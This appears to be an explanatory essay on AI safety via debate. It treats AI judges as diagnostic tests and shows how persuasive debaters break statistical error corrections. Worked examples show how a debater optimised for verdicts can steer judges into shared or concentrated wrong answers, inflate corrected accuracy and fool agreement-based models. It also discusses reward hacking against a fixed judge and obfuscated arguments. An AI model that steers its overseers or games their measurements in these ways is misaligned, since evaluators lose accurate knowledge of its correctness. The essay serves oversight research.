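# Persuasive AI debaters and the assumption that a test's errors stay fixed

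## How an AI debate is scored as if it were a diagnostic test

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Most ways of training a language model to behave well rely on human labels, where someone reads an answer and marks it good or bad. This works only as long as that person can tell which it is. Researchers therefore want to know whether a weaker judge (a person or a less capable model) can still pick out the right answer after hearing stronger models argue about it.

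Experimenters can't count a judge's mistakes if nobody knows the right answers, so they usually create a gap in knowledge artificially by withholding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. They gave the stories to the debating models but not to the judge, and had an answer key against which they could mark the judge's verdicts.

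### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the original game and illustrated it with a question about where to go on vacation. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, see the question and each gives an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue taking turns up to a limit, and then the judge names a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one can win only if the other loses. The argument that this favours the truth depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment.

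Consultancy is the same setup without Bob. A single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenters have given it (say, Alaska), and the judge may question it before deciding. The consultant brings up the passport, but faster service may never come up unless the judge thinks to ask about it.

Khan and colleagues used consultancy as the baseline for debate. They ran it for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, so a judge gained nothing by trusting or distrusting consultants in general. In their debates, the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Each debate ran for three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story.

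### The judge as a test

A judge sorts right answers from wrong ones much as a medical test sorts people who have a disease from people who don't, and both make some mistakes. Researchers score judges with a method borrowed almost unchanged from medicine. The proposed answer corresponds to the patient, and whether the answer is correct corresponds to whether the patient has the disease. The judge is the test, and accepting an answer counts as a positive result.

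Doctors assess a new test by comparing it with the best method they have for establishing the disease, called the reference standard. For an AI judge, the reference standard is a set of labels, usually from experts. Both kinds can be wrong. Khan and colleagues chose questions whose labels were very likely to be right, because every annotator who read the story without a time limit had picked the correct answer and rated the question unambiguous. Without that filter, annotators with the text in front of them got 89% of the dataset's hard questions right, even though the questions are only about what happens in a short story.

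Now suppose a consultant argues for 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and the judge accepts or rejects each one.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (600) | 540 (90%) | 60 (10%) |
| Answer is wrong (400) | 80 (20%) | 320 (80%) |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 20%. Medical papers usually report these as sensitivity, which is the TPR, and specificity, which is one minus the FPR. The two rates and their complements (10% and 80%) make up the judge's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each verdict when the answer is correct and when it is wrong. A question with four possible answers needs a four-by-four matrix, which also gives the probability that the judge chooses each particular wrong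 answer, information that a plain error rate leaves out.

These tables are routine in work with AI judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, for a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%.

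In a debate between two answers, the judge must accept exactly one, so accepting the wrong answer means rejecting the right one. The FPR is therefore one minus the TPR, and the judge's accuracy determines both.

### Corrections that start from known error rates

The share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. Rogan and Gladen pointed this out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and gave an adjustment for the test's errors. The same adjustment works for an AI judge when estimating what share of a model's answers are correct.

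Call the true share of correct answers p and the share that the judge accepts q. The accepted answers are a mixture of correct ones that got through and wrong ones that got through:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the table above, the judge accepts 620 answers out of 1,000, so q is 0.62, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60, the model's true accuracy. The raw 62% was close only because the judge's two kinds of mistake happened to nearly cancel out. If the same judge evaluated a model that is correct only 10% of the time, it would accept 27% of the answers, and the formula would correct that figure to 10%.

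The correction makes the estimate less precise, sometimes much less. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues worked through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found the test positive in 208 of 221 infected people and 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting with those rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from measuring the false-positive rate on only 32 people. The formula divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so the estimate becomes very unstable as the two approach each other. If they are equal, the test results give no information about prevalence.

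*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. The evaluator estimates the two rates by running the judge on a calibration set with human labels, then uses them in the formula for the unlabelled answers. The calibration set can be comparatively small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses the rates from just 164 calibration pairs to correct verdicts on 65,704.

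The other formula in this family turns the problem round. It treats the judge's accuracy as the unknown and corrects for mistakes by the experts. Say the judge is right on a share j of two-answer questions and the expert on a share e. They agree when both are right or when both are wrong, because with only two answers there is only one way to be wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement a is

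a = j × e + (1 − j) × (1 − e)

and solving for j gives

j = (a − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1)

If experts are right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with them on 74% of questions, the judge's accuracy is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80. Raw agreement understates the judge's accuracy by six percentage points because even a perfect judge would agree with these experts only 90% of the time. Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues get the same result in *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning* by scoring each question separately. When labels are wrong 10% of the time, a match scores 1.125 points and a mismatch scores −0.125, so the average over all questions is again 0.80.

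Label noise of this kind also makes two judges look closer in accuracy than they are. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that when two classifiers are scored against independent noisy labels, the real gap in their accuracy shrinks, on average, by the factor 2e − 1, where e is the accuracy of the labels. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a ten-point difference between two judges would be measured, on average, as eight points. Given enough questions, the better judge would still score higher.

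The correction depends on which two things are assumed to be independent. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume that the labeler and the classifier are independent and that the labeler's error rate is known, as in the formula above. Under those assumptions, a score of 74% against labels that are 90% reliable is corrected up to 80%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose evaluation uses machine-made labels in place of human ones, instead assumes that whether a prediction matches the machine label is independent of whether the machine label matches the human one. Under that assumption, the same score is corrected down to 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10, or about 69%.

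The two formulas also have to work together, because the TPR and FPR in Rogan–Gladen come from human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if those labels contain mistakes, the calibration set measures agreement with the annotator instead of correctness. Its remedy is, in effect, to run Rogan–Gladen on the humans first, which again requires known human error rates, and judge and human errors that are independent given the truth. The evaluator takes the share of judge-accepted answers that humans called correct and corrects it for human error to recover how many were really correct. Doing the same for the rejected answers gives the judge's TPR and FPR.

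### Corrections that start from agreement

All of this requires an error rate from outside. Dolatshah and colleagues describe one common way to get it for crowd workers, which is to mix in pre-labelled items without telling the workers which they are. This requires items whose answers are already known for certain. The second family of corrections doesn't need such items because it compares the labelers with one another.

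It isn't obvious that this should be possible, but a little algebra helps. The agreement equation above can also be written as

2a − 1 = (2j − 1) × (2e − 1)

One judge and one expert give one equation with two unknowns, so 74% agreement could come from accuracies of 80% and 90% or from many other pairs. Adding a third labeler who errs independently of both gives three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved without an answer key. Suppose the judge and the expert agree on 74% of questions, the expert and the third labeler on 66%, and the judge and the third labeler on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If e is the expert's accuracy, then (2e − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2e − 1 is 0.8 and the expert is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the judge and 70% for the third labeler.

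The square root could be either 0.8 or −0.8. Labelers who are all mostly right produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as labelers who are all mostly wrong, so choosing the positive root requires assuming that the labelers are, on average, better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general version of this idea, which allows any number of labelers and more than two possible answers. They wanted to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records, which contain measurement errors, even when the patient's true response was unavailable. In *data coding models*, a guide to fitting such models in the statistical language Stan, the raters are diagnostic tests and the items are patients. In a debate experiment, the judges and the experts would both be labelers, and nobody's labels would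 serve as the standard.

The estimation is a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to every item. The share of labelers who voted for each answer will do as a starting point.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth. For each labeler, count how often they gave each answer when the guess was A, when it was B, and so on. This gives every labeler a provisional confusion matrix. Also count how common each answer is overall.
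3. Return to the items. For each possible answer, take how common it is and multiply by the probability, according to the matrices from step 2, that each labeler would have given the label they actually gave. Rescale the results to add up to one. These are the new guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

Step 3 can produce a different result from a majority vote. Suppose the current matrices give one labeler an accuracy of 90% and two others 60%, and that A and B are equally common. The first labeler chose A and the other two chose B. The product for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the model gives A a probability of 80%, even though the majority chose B.

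Statisticians call this loop expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene described it as a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting error rates, but it can settle on a poor solution near a bad starting guess, as Gao and Zhou (2016) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. They designed a better starting guess for the two-answer case. They also constructed a crowd in which most labelers answer at random. In that crowd, majority voting fails to converge on the truth however many labelers take part, while the Dawid–Skene error rate falls exponentially.

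### What each family assumes

None of these formulas has a term for whoever wrote the arguments the judge read. They rely instead on assumptions about the errors.

For corrections that start from known error rates:

- The judge's TPR and FPR on the new answers are the same as on the calibration set. Edwards and colleagues call such rates transportable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the name "judge-invariance" for the version in which an evaluator reuses one set of rates across different models.
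- The TPR is higher than the FPR, by enough to keep the division stable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists this as a condition of the estimator. Strictly, the algebra needs only that the two differ.
- The calibration sample and the test sample are independent of each other, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses to work out the estimator's uncertainty.
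- The calibration labels are true, or their own error rates are known.
- For the agreement formula, there are two possible answers, the experts' accuracy is known and above one half, and whether the expert is right on a question gives no hint about whether the judge is.

For corrections that infer error rates from agreement, as in the Dawid–Skene model:

- Each item has one true answer from a fixed set.
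- Each labeler has a single confusion matrix, which applies to every item.
- Once the true answer is given, labelers err independently of one another.
- There are enough overlapping labelers to pin the rates down (three, in the simple two-answer case), and they are right more often than wrong on average.

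## What the fixed-error assumption says and three ways a persuader breaks it

A rapid HIV test misses some infections, but argument can't change its result. A debate judge reads text that someone wrote to influence the verdict, so the judge's error rates may depend on who wrote it.

### The assumption in symbols

Let z be the true answer to an item, v the judge's verdict, and x everything else about the item, such as its subject and difficulty. Let π be the debater's policy, which is the rule it follows in turning a question into arguments (in practice, a trained model). The fixed-error assumption is that, given z, neither x nor π makes any difference to the judge's answer probabilities:

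Pr(v | z, x, π) = Pr(v | z)

The right-hand side is the judge's confusion matrix. The same equation must hold for the expert, and errors must be independent, as corrections based on agreement already require.

With a persuader involved, the left-hand side doesn't simplify, because the verdict depends on the item x and the policy π as well as the truth. The confusion matrix therefore depends on the policy too. Training selects that policy for its effect on the judge by maximizing Pr(v = t | x, π), averaged over items, where t is the answer the debater has to argue for.

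The Rogan–Gladen formula requires less than the full equation. It needs only the judge's average TPR and FPR to be the same on the test set as on the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states the assumption in this form because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. If the assumption holds, the formula still works when the model's accuracy differs between the sets. In a simulation with a true accuracy of 50% on the test set, the estimate stayed unbiased as accuracy on the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%, while three other estimators that used the calibration data did not. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to label one calibration set and reuse it for every later model, including models that are much better at persuading the judge.

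The same paper acknowledges that length, style or type of prompt might affect the judge differently in the two sets, and suggests estimating separate confusion matrices for short and long responses, for example. This is a reasonable fix for features that someone has already identified, but a debater trained against the judge can benefit from any feature of an argument that sways the judge, including ones nobody thought to sort by.

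A judge's error rates can differ between models even when nobody is optimising against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared two models, neither trained against the judge, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. The gap between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind).

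Researchers can't always check whether a test's error rates stay fixed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the error rates from its calibration pairs to pairs of two human reviews, although the calibration set included no such pairs. The paper calls this transfer "a plausible but untested assumption".

### How this differs from ordinary bias in diagnostic studies

Medical researchers have long known that a test's errors can depend on things other than the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reviews the main ways this happens, several of which closely resemble problems in scoring AI judges.

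Some cases are harder than others. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of MRI for detecting ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without. They call this spectrum bias. In crowdsourcing, Gao and Zhou show how such differences can cause the Dawid–Skene model, which uses a single confusion matrix per worker, to mislabel items. Their example has two kinds of item, one common and one rare, and two equal groups of workers. Each group is 80% accurate on its own kind of item and guesses on the other. The model gives most of the weight to the specialists in the common items and so mislabels many of the rare ones, while a simple majority vote performs well. But nobody made the rare items hard for those workers; they were already hard before anyone collected a label.

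Two raters can also share a source of error without anyone trying to mislead them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can share training data and blind spots, and finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) identifies 51 items on which all nine of its judges were wrong. Where all nine chose the same wrong label, reweighting their votes cannot recover the right one.

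A third problem arises when the people who produce the reference standard know the test result. Pavlou and colleagues distinguish diagnostic review bias, where a positive test makes a doctor search the reference scan harder for disease, from incorporation bias, where the test result is itself part of the reference. In one study of blocked brain shunts, the reference was the decision to operate, made by neurosurgeons who had already seen the scans being evaluated. An expert who reads the debate transcript before labelling the item is in a similar position. Hiding the transcript and verdict from the expert solves this problem, but the expert can still make mistakes alone, and a debater can still steer the judge into the same mistakes.

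In all of these cases the errors have a pattern that doesn't change in response to the judge or the person measuring it, so more data from the same hospital, or a better model of item difficulty, will describe it more accurately. But a debater's training moves the judge's errors towards whatever wins verdicts, and further training can move them again. The debater doesn't need to know anything about the statistics for this to happen, because the damage to the estimate is a side effect of trying to win.

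A persuader can break the fixed-error assumption by raising the judge's error rate, causing errors on items the expert also gets wrong, or concentrating the errors on one chosen wrong answer.

### A higher error rate

Take a judge who accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones during calibration. A new model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions but argues better, so the judge now accepts 40% of its wrong answers. The judge accepts 540 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, for a raw score of 70%. Rogan–Gladen, still using the old rates, gives

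(0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.714

The true figure is 60%, so the corrected score is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected one. If the previous version of the model was also right 60% of the time but had not yet learned to persuade, its corrected score would have been 60%. A researcher would then record an 11-point improvement, even though the model had only become more persuasive.

The size of the mistake is

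(1 − p) × (rise in FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where p is the model's true accuracy and the rates in the denominator are the old ones. Here that is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.114. A judge who was less discriminating to begin with, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, would turn the same rise in the FPR into an error of 20 points.

This breach is, in principle, the easiest to repair. Fresh labels on the new model's own answers would show that the FPR is now 40%, and the formula would then give (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. The repair fails if the experts who label those answers make the same mistakes as the judge.

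### Errors where the expert is also wrong

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The expert gets 50 wrong, and the judge gets 150 wrong, including those 50.

Both are right on 850 questions and both are wrong on 50, so they agree on 900, or 90%. The agreement formula, with the expert's accuracy correctly entered as 95%, gives

(0.90 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.944

The judge's true accuracy is 85%. Raw agreement overstated it by 5 points, and the correction increased the overstatement to 9.4 points. The correction treats most disagreements on the 50 questions the expert got wrong as cases where the judge was right but marked wrong, and it adds credit for them. But this judge was never right when the expert was wrong, so it should have received no credit.

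The result depends on how many of the expert's mistakes the judge shares. The judge below is wrong on 150 questions in every row.

| Expert mistakes shared by the judge | Raw agreement | Corrected score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 85% |
| 7.5 (the average if errors are independent) | 81.5% | 85.0% | 85% |
| 25 | 85.0% | 88.9% | 85% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 85% |

In general, the corrected score is too high by 2c / (2e − 1), where e is the expert's accuracy and c is the share of questions that the judge and the expert both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the last row, c is 0.05 − 0.0075 = 0.0425, so the corrected score is too high by 2 × 0.0425 / 0.9, or 9.4 points. Once a debater gets the judge to share 16 of the expert's 50 mistakes, the corrected score is further from the truth than raw agreement.

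The agreement data don't reveal this, because a judge who really was right 94.4% of the time, with errors independent of the expert's, would also produce about 900 agreements and 100 disagreements.

Medical statisticians have run into the same problem with correlated tests. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated methods that correct a test's sensitivity and specificity for a reference with known error rates. The best method, from Staquet and colleagues, worked well when the errors were independent, although it could return impossible values when the disease was very rare or very common. All the methods they tried did poorly when the errors were dependent. One scenario had a covariance of 0.05 between the two tests, close to the 0.0425 in the example above.

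These corrections can be large. One clinical dataset compares a cytology test for precancerous lesions with biopsy as the reference. The cytology test's sensitivity is 65% if biopsy is treated as perfect and 89% after the Staquet correction. The correction assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. The two-by-two table of results can't be used to check this assumption, because estimating the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity uses all the information in the table.

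*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of how correlation with the reference test can inflate a new test's measured sensitivity. The reference test detects half of all true cases and gives no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. Its measured sensitivity is also 80% if the two tests are independent among people who have the disease, but rises to 96% if their correlation in that group is 0.4.

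Shared errors can also reverse a comparison. Suppose researchers compare the steered judge with a judge who used a different protocol and was wrong on only 120 questions, with errors independent of the expert's. The second judge is more accurate, at 88% against 85%, but scores 84.2% before correction and 88% after it, while the steered judge scores 90% before and 94.4% after. Dorner and Hardt's result that the better of two judges still comes out ahead, given enough questions, relied on the label noise being independent of both. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations of medical tests that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's and the other's didn't. Comparing a persuasive debater with a plain one could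 easily create that imbalance.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a judge and an expert who are both wrong may still disagree. To produce false agreement, the debater has to lead the judge to the same wrong answer the expert gave.

### Errors gathered on one wrong answer

An error is steered if a debater was trying to get the judge to choose that wrong answer. In a debate between two answers, every error is steered, because one debater is always arguing for the wrong answer. With four answers, if a judge is wrong 30% of the time and the errors fall evenly, each wrong answer gets 10%. If a debater is steering, one wrong answer may get the whole 30%. The error rate is the same, but the effect on methods that infer the truth from agreement is very different.

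Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest considering latent class models when a test and its reference are dependent. The Dawid–Skene model is one of these, but its basic version also assumes independent errors, and steering can make it fail completely.

Suppose three judges answer 100 questions, each with four possible answers, after reading the same debater's arguments. All three are right on 70 questions, but on each of the other 30 the debater persuades them all to choose the same wrong answer. Each judge's accuracy is 70%, and the accuracy of an expert who never saw the arguments is 100%.

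To keep the arithmetic short, give each labeler a single accuracy, let mistakes fall evenly over the three wrong answers, and let all four answers be equally common. The estimation loop then runs as follows:

1. The first guess at the truth is the share of votes. On each of the 30 steered questions, the wrong answer gets three votes out of four, or 75%, and the right answer gets 25%.
2. Measured against those guesses, each judge has an accuracy of (70 + 30 × 0.75) / 100 = 92.5%. The expert has (70 + 30 × 0.25) / 100 = 77.5%.
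3. On a steered question, the product for the wrong answer is 0.925³ × 0.075, or about 0.059. For the right answer it is 0.025³ × 0.775, or about 0.000012. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.98%.
4. In the next round each judge's estimated accuracy is almost 100% and the expert's is almost exactly 70%. Further rounds hardly change this.

The model has swapped the accuracies of the judges and the expert. A researcher who trusted the output would accept the judges' answers, including 30 wrong ones, as true and might reasonably stop paying the expert.

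The swap happens because the model assumes the judges make mistakes independently. On a steered question, either the expert is wrong or all three judges are. A labeler with 70% accuracy has a 10% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, so an expert mistake has a probability of 0.1, while three independent judges all giving that same wrong answer has a probability of 0.001. The model therefore treats an expert mistake as more likely. If the judges really were independent and 70% accurate, they would all choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3 questions in 100. Here they did so on 30, because one debater persuaded all of them.

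The usual safeguards don't help. The judges are right 70% of the time, far above the 25% they would get by guessing, so they meet the condition that labelers do better than chance. Adding more judges who read the same arguments makes the model more confident in the wrong answers. Adding experts who haven't read the arguments does help, but with three perfect experts and three steered judges, the two explanations fit the data equally well. The correct explanation fits better only when a fourth expert is added.

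### Which steps are mathematics and which need experiments

These examples show what would happen if a debater produced such errors, but not that debaters do produce them. The argument that persuasive debaters break the corrections has several premises, and algebra can settle only some of them.

1. *The corrections are guaranteed to work only if their assumptions about errors hold.* This is mathematics. A corrected score could still be right by luck, for example if the judge became more credulous about wrong answers and more suspicious of right ones by amounts that happened to cancel.

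2. *The judge's error rates depend on the arguments as well as the truth.* This needs experiments, and the evidence for it is good. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), moving from consultancy to debate cut the judge's FPR by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points on three pairings of models, while the rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly flat. People respond to presentation too: Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used manipulative rhetoric, though they had selected debates whose rhetoric moved at least one AI judge.

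3. *A debater whose reward is the verdict earns as much from a wrong answer the judge accepts as from a right one.* This is mathematics, or really just the definition of the reward. It doesn't follow that training will produce persuasive wrong answers. Being right may be the easier way to win, especially against an opponent who gets paid for pointing out mistakes.

4. *Training does find arguments that raise the judge's errors.* This needs experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed it when they trained a model against a fixed judge with no opponent, and found that a critic with a word limit held it back.

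5. *The errors of different judges fall on the same wrong answer.* This is partly mathematics. If several judges read a case for one answer, then by definition all their steered errors are on that answer. How often the judges fall for it on the same questions is a matter for experiments.

6. *The judge's errors fall where the expert is also wrong.* This needs experiments, and it is the least secure premise. A debater whose reward comes only from the judge has no direct reason to care what the expert thinks.

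The judge's and the expert's errors could still coincide in at least two ways. A common misconception may be easy to argue for and may also have misled the expert. Or the expert's labels may feed back into training. Suppose a model gives 1,000 persuasive wrong answers, experts miss 5% of them, and training eliminates nine-tenths of those the experts catch. That leaves 95 that experts catch and 50 that they miss. The share that experts miss has risen from 5% to 34%, without the model targeting the experts' weak spots.

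The experiments on persuasion so far are poorly suited to testing this. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with checkable answers, Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known culprits, and Khan and colleagues filtered out questions with doubtful labels. Reliable answer keys let the researchers count the judges' mistakes, but they leave almost no expert mistakes for a debater to exploit. A judge who shares all the expert's errors is therefore a worst case, and these studies don't show how close a trained debater would come to it.

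## Whether an opposing debater keeps judges from being steered

A consultant can talk a judge into a wrong answer partly because nobody answers back, whereas a debater faces an opponent who wins by rebutting its arguments. If opponents reliably exposed false arguments, a debater trained to win would learn to argue for the truth, and judges wouldn't make more mistakes as debaters became more persuasive.

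### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Irving and colleagues hoped that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty would win in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own). Both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for anything the other had missed.

This wouldn't keep the judge's error rates fixed, because they would fall as debaters improved. But a correction that used the old rates would then usually underrate the model, which is a much smaller problem than giving it credit for having learned to persuade. For example, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones during calibration. If a better opponent cut the second figure to 10% and left the first unchanged, a model that was right 60% of the time would get a corrected score of about 54%.

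In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer instead, which is a harsher test of the judge. This is also more useful for studying steering, because the experimenters know which wrong answer the debater was arguing for.

Irving and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only the six pixels the debaters revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters weren't trained to debate, but before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations of the game using the judge itself, so they could predict its response. Without a debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels. With one, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted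 as a win for the dishonest side if any of the nine wrong digits could win.

That is a good result against opponents with full access to the judge, but the rules favoured the honest debater. A debater couldn't fake a pixel, and the liar had to name its digit at the start and stick to it. The liar did much better when it could adapt its lie during the game. In a verbal debate, a debater can misdescribe the evidence and change its story in ways that are hard to identify. Irving and colleagues also worried about lies that the judge already believes. To refute one, the honest debater may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

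### Arguments too long for anyone to check

An opponent has to find the error in a dishonest argument before refuting it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in debates they ran with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had very little chance of finding. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

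Suppose Alice's argument has 99 steps, and all of them must be true for her conclusion to follow. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but if he can challenge only one step, he has a 1 in 99 chance of picking the false one. If he misses, the judge watches Alice successfully defend a sound step. It wouldn't help for the judge to reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too.

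It is often impossible to write out a whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation short enough for an AI to follow can have a human-checkable version that is too long even for the AI to produce. Debate protocols therefore break a claim into smaller claims and follow only one branch, so errors in the many other branches can go unnoticed.

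*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to solve the problem. "Doubly-efficient" debate works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a narrower class of problems. "Prover-estimator" debate covers problems whose answer doesn't depend on any one small claim. But its guarantee holds only on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does.

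Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate and gives a guarantee for each individual question. They illustrate it with a claim that depends on a majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him about a one in four chance of catching a false claim.

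If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too fragile, and if he does, she loses immediately.

Otherwise, the paper that Bob picked becomes the new claim. Alice breaks it down the same way, and the judge rules only on the last and smallest question. If Bob has a one in four chance at each of three levels, he catches a false claim in at least 1 debate in 64. About 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking every branch would take 99³ questions, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions can do substantially better.

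### What the proofs assume about the judge

These protocols deal with an opponent who can't find the error, but they don't help when the judge hears about the error and still sides with the liar.

Li and colleagues model the judge as a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. A claim at the lowest level is true exactly when that function returns yes, so the judge is right by definition. The question is the function's only input, so the answer is the same no matter who is arguing or how they present their case. This is the fixed-error assumption with the error rate set to zero. Li and colleagues say that all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgment as a black box of this kind.

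Even small errors would matter. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims at the lowest level, independently each time. Over 190 debates, an honest Alice would lose at least one about 85% of the time, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Someone could require more losses before concluding that she lied, but would first need to know how often the judge makes this mistake. If Bob is good at making true claims sound false, a rate measured with a less persuasive Bob can't be used to set that number.

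The theory shows that an honest debater can lead the judge to a question that settles the debate, as long as the judge answers it correctly. It therefore can't show that the judge's errors stay fixed. Experiments are needed to measure how often people and models answer such questions correctly when someone is arguing for the wrong answer.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasion by using best-of-N sampling instead of training a debater to persuade. At each turn, the model on each side of the debate wrote several candidate arguments, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive one. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants, who argue without an opponent, became more persuasive.

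In both protocols, therefore, the judges' error rates depended on who was arguing, so the fixed-error assumption failed. In debate, at least, the rates moved in the harmless direction.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other tasks. An honest debater could answer a false claim about the hidden story with a verified quotation that the judge could trust. That is closer to revealing a pixel than to winning an argument about a mathematical proof.

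Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was weak or absent when the judge could see all the information. This suggests that some of the benefit in the story experiments came from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge check an argument. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, returned to reading comprehension and still found a benefit when they trained the debaters to win, but the judge in that task also couldn't see the text.

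### Average accuracy can hide steering

Studies of debate usually report how often the judge is right. This accuracy rate is a poor measure of how easily a debater could lead the judge to a particular wrong answer, because persuasion towards the truth on some questions can offset persuasion away from it on others.

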